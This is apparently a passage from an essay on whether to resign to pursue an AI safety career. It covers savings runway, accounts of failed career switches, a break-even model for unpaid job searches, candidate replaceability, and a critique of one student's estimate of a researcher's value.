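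The author answered that readers who fit the description already spend many unpaid hours on applications and could spend them on volunteering or a project instead. Nobody would have to resign to follow this advice, but it doesn't help a parent who has no spare hours. The author also assumed that a good volunteer is more likely to be hired than a stranger, and would not discourage applications from people with a real chance.

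One reader proposed that rejection letters link to the post, but another felt this would come across as refusing to fund people and telling them to do the work for free. A defender of unpaid work, who had worked full-time for five years without a salary and used up most of their savings, replied that nobody profits from it because the volunteer helps produce something everyone needs. That is fair for someone who can afford to work unpaid and chooses to knowingly. But an organisation that could pay and doesn't still saves a wage, and if free work becomes the normal way into the field, people without savings drop out whatever their ability. A volunteer can limit the risk by agreeing on a specific task and an end date at the start.

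Another commenter objected that policy work needs contacts, skills and credentials, and that people who don't know what they are doing can cause harm. The author replied that the work could be as modest as fixing mistakes on an organisation's website, but conceded the general point, having gone into a form of policy advocacy. The author's safeguards were to learn from others, keep projects short, ask for criticism, and trust sensible people to speak up about anything harmful. That trust is a weak safeguard, because officials will rarely tell an amateur what went wrong in a bad meeting. The safer way to test your fit for policy work is to help people who already know the officials.

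### How many months of savings

A commenter in the same thread gave the most specific advice on runway, which is how long a person can live without a salary. The commenter wrote that being financially stable means never feeling short of money, which for almost everyone requires savings for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond what you plan to use. The commenter later said three years' money was enough to quit on, with two years for the work and one for finding more money. They advised anyone with less to look for projects to do in evenings and weekends. They didn't recommend any of this as a first job, because at least six months under a boss teaches basic habits that most graduates lack.

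The two figures fit together, since three years is a two-year plan plus the preferred extra year. For someone who spends $4,000 a month:

| Plan | Months of money | Savings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12-month search plus six months | 18 | $72,000 |
| 12-month search plus a year | 24 | $96,000 |
| Three years before quitting outright | 36 | $144,000 |

Planning for 12 months of study and job hunting is realistic. In a guide for people who want the same kind of job, the research engineer whom BlueDot initially rejected tells them to expect the process to take about a year, depending on background, and to make sure they can afford it. Someone who resigns with exactly a year's savings will therefore run out of money if it takes longer.

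*Earning to Save*, an older post on the EA Forum, came to a similar range. It argued that the 6 to 12 months of savings 80,000 Hours then recommended was too little, and that people should hold 12 to 36 months' worth, enough to live comfortably without moving in with their parents. It also recommended saving at least 10% of net income. Someone who saves 10% and lives on the rest needs nine months to save one month's costs, and so 13.5 years to save 18 months' worth. Someone who saves half their income needs 18 months. Under these rules, well-paid people with modest expenses can resign within a couple of years, but most others have to keep earning.

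People with dependants need more savings, and a mistake can do them more harm. A household that lives on one salary and spends $8,000 a month needs $144,000 to $192,000 for the same 12-month search. The former Huawei researcher had a family and couldn't move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the work is. It makes sense for someone in that position to test their fit part-time, then apply for remote or local jobs, and resign only with a signed offer. Part-time work or a partner's steady income reduces the savings needed. If the person who spends $4,000 a month earned $2,000 a month during the year's search, they would need $48,000, including the six-month cushion.

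### Two attempts that ended

In 2017 a web developer quit to spend a year teaching themselves machine learning, roughly following a curriculum Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, laid out on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They checked the plan with several people, including an 80,000 Hours adviser. After a year, none of the safety organisations they had applied to, including OpenAI, had made them an offer. By then they were too burnt out to try for an ordinary machine-learning job, so they went back to web development. They now count the year as one of their failures. They advised anyone starting a similar year to apply for funding at once, find other people to study with, and set a firm date for returning to work. They suggested four to six months, and certainly less than 12, unless the person had made progress that excited somebody else.

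Richard Möhn was more careful but still ran out of money. He began in 2016 as a research student in southern Japan, then supported himself with part-time work, which he quit only when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed to fund him. The funding covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then turned down his applications, and he knew of no organisation that would hire him remotely. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Möhn wrote that he needed $5,000 a month, because a freelancer has to pay for social insurance and save for gaps between grants.

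At first he blamed himself for chasing results and jobs before he had learned the basics of machine learning, which he ended up studying three times. Nine months later he thought projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, so that each could build on the last. He had also noticed that he liked software because he could tell when it worked, while research left him doubting whether he was being useful. A project can reveal that preference in a few months instead of four years.

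Both stories predate MATS, and the web developer warns that the community and the economy were very different then. But it is still risky to depend on one funder or a handful of employers.

Another independent alignment researcher kept a normal industry job and did the research as a hobby until they had secured new income. The researcher calls this an extremely low-risk option but says some jobs leave no time or energy for it. They were replying to someone who worried about people in love with the idea of being an independent researcher, and who advised them to decide beforehand when they would look for other work if the income hadn't appeared.

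### Whether testing wastes scarce years

People with short timelines object that this caution uses up the years that matter most. If AGI arrives in 2029, someone who spends 2027 on evening courses has lost much of the time they had to help.

Most of the tests take only weeks, even alongside a job. A 70-hour project takes ten weeks at seven hours a week, compared with about two weeks for someone who has resigned, so keeping the job delays the result by about two months. Applications involve a lot of waiting, which takes just as long after resigning. The case for resigning first is stronger for a long test. Reproducing a paper in 300 hours takes about eight weeks full-time and most of a year in the evenings. Someone who has already done well on the shorter tests could take unpaid leave for it, or ask for a three- or four-day week.

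Short timelines can also be a reason to save less or more. The web developer who quit in 2017 now worries less about saving, partly because the future those savings would pay for may look so different. The commenter who recommended the extra six to 12 months warned of returning to a job market disrupted by automation, which is a reason to save more before resigning from an office job.

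## When the expected gain exceeds the cost of resigning

To weigh an unpaid job search against a salary, you need to estimate how much a safety job would be worth to you, how likely you are to get one and what the search would cost. In 2025 an EA Forum user who had been making these estimates for themselves published a model that combines them. Its example is Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about 10% of her income to charity and has saved enough for six months without pay. She would stop work, apply for jobs at existing AI safety organisations, and return to her old job if her savings ran out before she found one.

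### The break-even probability

| Symbol | Meaning | Alice's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that one application leads to a job | Unknown |
| λ | Applications per year | 24 |
| ℓ | Runway, in years | 0.5 |
| c | Yearly cost of being out of work | $50,000 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which future gains lose value | 1/3 |
| Δu | Yearly gain if hired | $22,000 |

Δu is the sum, in dollars, of the change in Alice's pay, the change in her donations and the value she puts on the good the job would do. The model's author assumes she would lose $78,000 a year in pay and donations if she gets a job, and would spend $25,000 on a six-month search if it fails. The remaining figures are illustrative. If she values a year of the work at $100,000, Δu is $22,000 a year. With ρ at one third, a gain that recurs every year is worth three times its annual amount today, so getting a job is worth Δu/ρ, or $66,000.

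Offers arrive at a rate of λp per year, so the chance of getting at least one before the money runs out is 1 − e^(−λpℓ). Each application costs Alice c/λ, or about $2,083, in time out of work. She breaks even when that equals her chance of success multiplied by the $66,000:

p∗ = (c/λ) ÷ (Δu/ρ) = cρ/(λΔu) ≈ 3.2%

At that probability, Alice has about a 32% chance of finding a job within six months. She would probably fail, but the gamble would still be fair by her own values. A 3.2% chance is close to the acceptance rate at many research fellowships, although Alice's own chance could be much higher or lower.

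Her runway doesn't appear in the formula for p∗. The expected value of the whole search shows why:

EV = (λpΔu/ρ − c) × (1 − e^(−(ρ + λp)ℓ)) ÷ (ρ + λp)

The first bracket is the expected gain from a year of searching minus its cost. The rest is the expected discounted length of the search, which is always positive. If one week of searching is worth its cost, so is the next, because the only change is that Alice has less money. A longer runway therefore makes the expected net gain or loss larger, but it can't turn one into the other.

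The weakest input is Δu, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the value Alice puts on the work fell by just 11%, from $100,000 a year to $89,000, Δu would halve to $11,000 and the break-even probability would double to 6.3%. At $78,000 or less, the search would not be justified even if she were certain to succeed.

The discount rate matters nearly as much. Alice would need only a 0.9% chance per application if she expected the gain to last about ten years, but 9.5% if she expected it to last one year. Short timelines therefore raise the threshold, unless she also thinks, as many people with short timelines do, that a year of safety work now is worth much more than $100,000.

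### Searching while employed

For an employee who applies in the evenings, c is close to zero, and so is the break-even probability. Suppose Alice keeps her job and sends eight applications a year. At the same 3.2% chance per application, six months of evening applications are worth about $7,200, compared with nothing for the unpaid search. The four applications she sends in that time take 15 hours each, or 60 hours in total, so the evening search is worthwhile unless she values her spare time at more than $120 an hour.

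| Chance per application | Six months unpaid, 12 applications | Six months employed, 4 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$14,900 | $2,400 |
| 3.2% | $0 | $7,200 |
| 5% | $10,200 | $11,100 |
| 10% | $29,500 | $20,200 |

Resigning has to do better than searching in the evenings while employed, as well as break even. On these figures, it does so only if each application has more than about a 5.3% chance of success. Even then, someone who keeps their job can continue searching after six months, when someone who resigned would have to stop.

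Resigning could also improve Alice's applications by giving her time to finish a serious project or move to a city where organisations hire. If it raised her chance from 3.2% to about 4.4%, the unpaid search would match the $7,200. A transition grant reduces c, and one that covered half her costs would lower the break-even probability to 1.6%.

Evidence from the wider labour market suggests that leaving a job makes applications less successful. In *Job Search Behavior Among the Employed and Non‐Employed*, Faberman, Mueller and colleagues (2022) used a yearly survey that began in 2013 and found that employed people were at least three times as effective at finding work as the unemployed, and got better offers. If the same ratio held per application, the 24 applications a year Alice would send while unpaid would produce no more offers than eight sent while employed.

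Part of the gap must come from differences between employed and unemployed people, since people employers want are less likely to be unemployed. In a working paper with the same title, Faberman, Mueller and colleagues (2017) reported that the employed got more offers per application and higher pay offers even after allowing for characteristics the survey recorded. They estimated that unrecorded differences explained less than a third of the remaining gap in pay offers. But few unemployed people in such a survey will have resigned to retrain for a chosen field, and a safety organisation may view that more favourably than an ordinary employer would. For those who do resign to retrain, the ratio is probably smaller than three, though it is unlikely to fall below one unless they used the time well.

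### Who would have done the work otherwise

So far Alice has counted everything the job achieves as her own impact. If a nearly identical candidate would have taken the job instead, her counterfactual impact is small. Its size depends on how much candidates differ, and the model compares two possibilities for that difference.

In the first, candidates' impact follows an exponential distribution, where most are fairly similar and very large differences are rare. If the average candidate for a job has an impact of μ, the best of 100 candidates has an expected impact of about 5.2μ and the second best about 4.2μ. With 1,000 candidates, these rise to about 7.5μ and 6.5μ. The gap is μ in both cases, so the person hired adds only what an average candidate would have achieved, however large the pool. If Alice's $100,000 is what the best of 100 achieves, her counterfactual impact is about $19,000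 a year, far less than the $78,000 she gives up, so Δu becomes negative.

In the second, impact follows a Fréchet distribution, where a few candidates are many times better than the rest. The gap between the person hired and the person displaced then grows in proportion to (N/K)^(1/α) for N applicants and K jobs, where a lower α means more extreme differences. If α is 2, four times as many applicants for the same number of jobs doubles the counterfactual impact. Getting a job against heavy competition is then good evidence that you are one of the few exceptional candidates. This is a much weaker reason to start applying, because most applicants will find that they are not.

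80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) found the same contrast in an older simulation. As the pool of simulated applicants grew, the gap between the best two shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations under a normal distribution but widened under a log-normal one. The result depended on how spread out the log-normal distribution was. 80,000 Hours suspected that top candidates in research differ widely but was very unsure, and noted that the best people may not apply because they want a more senior job.

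Employers report large gaps in value between their first and second choices for a job. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders of effective-altruism organisations put the gap at $88,737 on average for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. They estimated the loss from leaving the post empty at about $272,000 and $1.45 million, so the gap was about a third of the job's value in both cases. The median gaps were much lower, at $50,000 and $225,000, so a few large answers pull up the averages.

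That third is what an exponential distribution would give with about ten candidates. It fits a round in which hundreds apply and ten are serious candidates, but also one with more serious candidates and more unequal talent. The survey was small, and employers have a reason to describe good people as hard to replace, since they want them to apply. Still, a third seems a better starting guess than zero or one. On that guess, the work would have to be worth about $240,000 a year for Alice's counterfactual impact to cover the $78,000.

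Alice's impact also depends on what the runner-up does instead. Her impact is larger than the gap between the two of them if she frees the runner-up to do another useful job, but not if the runner-up goes back to web development.

### Too many applicants or too few

A pay cut hurts Alice but costs the field nothing, since the organisation keeps the money. If it deters her from applying, the field may lose a candidate it would have gained from considering. This is why, in the model, too few people apply when candidates are similar. But too many apply when they ignore the fact that someone else would otherwise fill the job. If a hundred applicants each credit themselves with the job's full value, together they will spend far more on searching than the best of them adds.

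In the model, when talent is very unequal, far too many people apply even if they allow for replacement. In one version, about 11,600 applicants would be best for the field, but 178,000 would apply. The reason given is that Alice's cost per application multiplied by ρ is $690, while she would normally donate $18,000 in a year.

This comparison doesn't work because it sets the cost of one application against a full year of lost donations. Over the same six months, Alice's search costs her $25,000 and the charities she supports $9,000. Because she bears more of the cost than the field does, she will, if anything, give up too early if she judges her counterfactual impact correctly. It's still reasonable to worry about too many applicants, but only if people forget that the runner-up could have done the job or overrate their own chances. We can't tell from the acceptance figures whether people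 more often give up too early or apply when they shouldn't, since a field with very unequal talent would reject most applicants even if the right number applied.

### Donating the cost of the search

Alice could keep her job and donate what the search would have cost. At the break-even probability, she would expect to spend about $19,000 rather than $25,000, because she might find a job early. The donation would certainly reach an organisation, while the search has a one-in-three chance of success and would interrupt her usual giving.

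If Alice's only aim is to do good, donating the $19,000 does more good unless she would achieve at least $48,000 a year more than the person she displaced. That is about half the $100,000 value she puts on the job's work, and above the third that employers report. If she would also be willing to give away the $60,000 a year by which her pay would have fallen, the threshold rises to about $108,000 a year, which is more than the work's whole value.

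Most people wouldn't make the $19,000 donation. Someone prepared to live on savings for six months to get a job they want may not want to give the same money away, so for them the donation isn't a real alternative. The calculation also depends on a dollar donated to a safety organisation being worth a dollar of safety work. If much of the money expected from Anthropic's staff arrives in 2027 and organisations still can't find experienced people, an extra donation will buy less than it does now, and a person who can do the work unsupervised will be worth more.

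### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that every application has the same chance of success, p, regardless of earlier rejections. In the earlier example where one applicant in ten is strong, someone who doesn't know whether they are strong starts with a 3% chance per application, but this falls to about 1.2% after five rejections, well below Alice's threshold. The argument that runway doesn't matter then fails, because the next week of searching has a lower expected value than the previous one.

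In this example, Alice can also get her old job back whenever she wants it. If she instead needed three more months to find a job, at a cost of $12,500, the break-even probability would rise from 3.2% to about 4.3%. It would rise further if the new job paid less than the old one. The length of the runway matters here too, since a longer search is less likely to fail.

The model gives the last $5,000 of someone's savings the same weight as the first. That is defensible when measuring the good a job does, since thousands of people are making similar bets and the total matters most to the world. But it underweights losses that would leave a family unable to pay rent. A person who would be in serious trouble after a failed search needs a chance of success well above p∗, and the formula doesn't show how much higher. It also leaves out job satisfaction, which could justify a lower threshold for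 someone who is miserable in their current job.

*Slot hiring vs bar hiring*, from a management blog, contrasts employers who fill a set number of jobs with those who hire everyone above a certain standard. Under the second system, a good applicant needn't displace anybody, so the full value of their work counts towards the expected gain. But employers raise the standard when too many people meet it, because they have limited money and management time, so a strong hire today can still keep out someone who applies next month. Founding an organisation avoids the competition for existing jobs and may create new ones, though the founder then competes for funding.

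The replacement calculations also assume that employers know exactly how good each candidate is. When 80,000 Hours added random error to employers' judgements, the gap between the top two candidates shrank. Errors give weaker applicants a better chance of being hired, but sometimes the runner-up would have done the job better, so the hire does harm on balance. A recruiter at the Centre for Effective Altruism with more than six years' hiring experience couldn't remember a round in which the top two were indistinguishable, and guessed that the first choice might often be twice as good as the second. But recruiters make that judgement when hiring, and they rarely see the second choice do the job.

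### The estimate of $5 million a year

In 2026 a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania, choosing between safety research and becoming an entrepreneur who donates large sums, estimated that one early-career safety researcher does as much good as giving about $5.1 million a year to GiveWell, which directs money to cost-effective global health charities. Replacing Alice's $22,000 with that figure lowers her break-even probability to about one in 7,000, which would mean almost anyone should resign. The estimate is so large that its inputs need checking.

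The student multiplied the reduction in risk that one researcher causes by the number of people at stake, and then by the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities. The main inputs were:

- a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe;
- a 5% cut in that risk for each doubling of all the safety research done so far;
- 3.6 years of work between graduating in 2029 and the arrival of AGI, counted as 1.7 years of an average researcher's output;
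- about 90 billion present and future people, after allowing for other ways humanity might die out;
- $4,000 to save a life.

The calculation assumes the person already has a research job. It leaves out the cost of searching and the chance of rejection, so someone deciding whether to resign would have to multiply the result by their chance of getting in. To account for replacement, the student assumed that 30% of the researcher's work wouldn't otherwise have happened, and called this a judgement call. It happens to be close to the third that employers report.

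A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the student had misquoted the group's 2022 estimate as 0.75%, when it was 25%. Using the correct figure would make the estimated value of the work more than thirty times higher. The forecast of when AGI would arrive was also from 2023, not January 2026 as the student had written. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, accepted both corrections and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, but didn't change the post. The Samotsvety member thought most of the other inputs looked reasonable.

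The 5% figure isn't based on measurements, as the student said. Other commenters doubted that the effect is always positive. One believed that much past safety research had sped up AI development by making AI easier to sell, and advised people not to start a safety career until they could explain how they would avoid doing the same. The student suggested allowing a 10% chance that the work raises risk by as much as it would otherwise lower it. That would reduce the estimate by only a fifth, but a 50% chance would reduce it to zero.

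For someone who already accepts the case for AI safety, the most useful correction is to compare the work with donations to AI safety rather than to GiveWell. Several commenters asked why this wasn't the comparison, and one thought that much less than $1 million a year given to safety work would do more good than $5 million given to GiveWell. If a donor can hire an additional researcher as good as you for $200,000 a year, your work is worth about $200,000 a year in donations to safety, even if it is also worth millions in donations to global health. When Alice's alternative is to fund AI safety, her Δu is measured in dollars donated to safety, and her break-even probability goes back to a few per cent or more.
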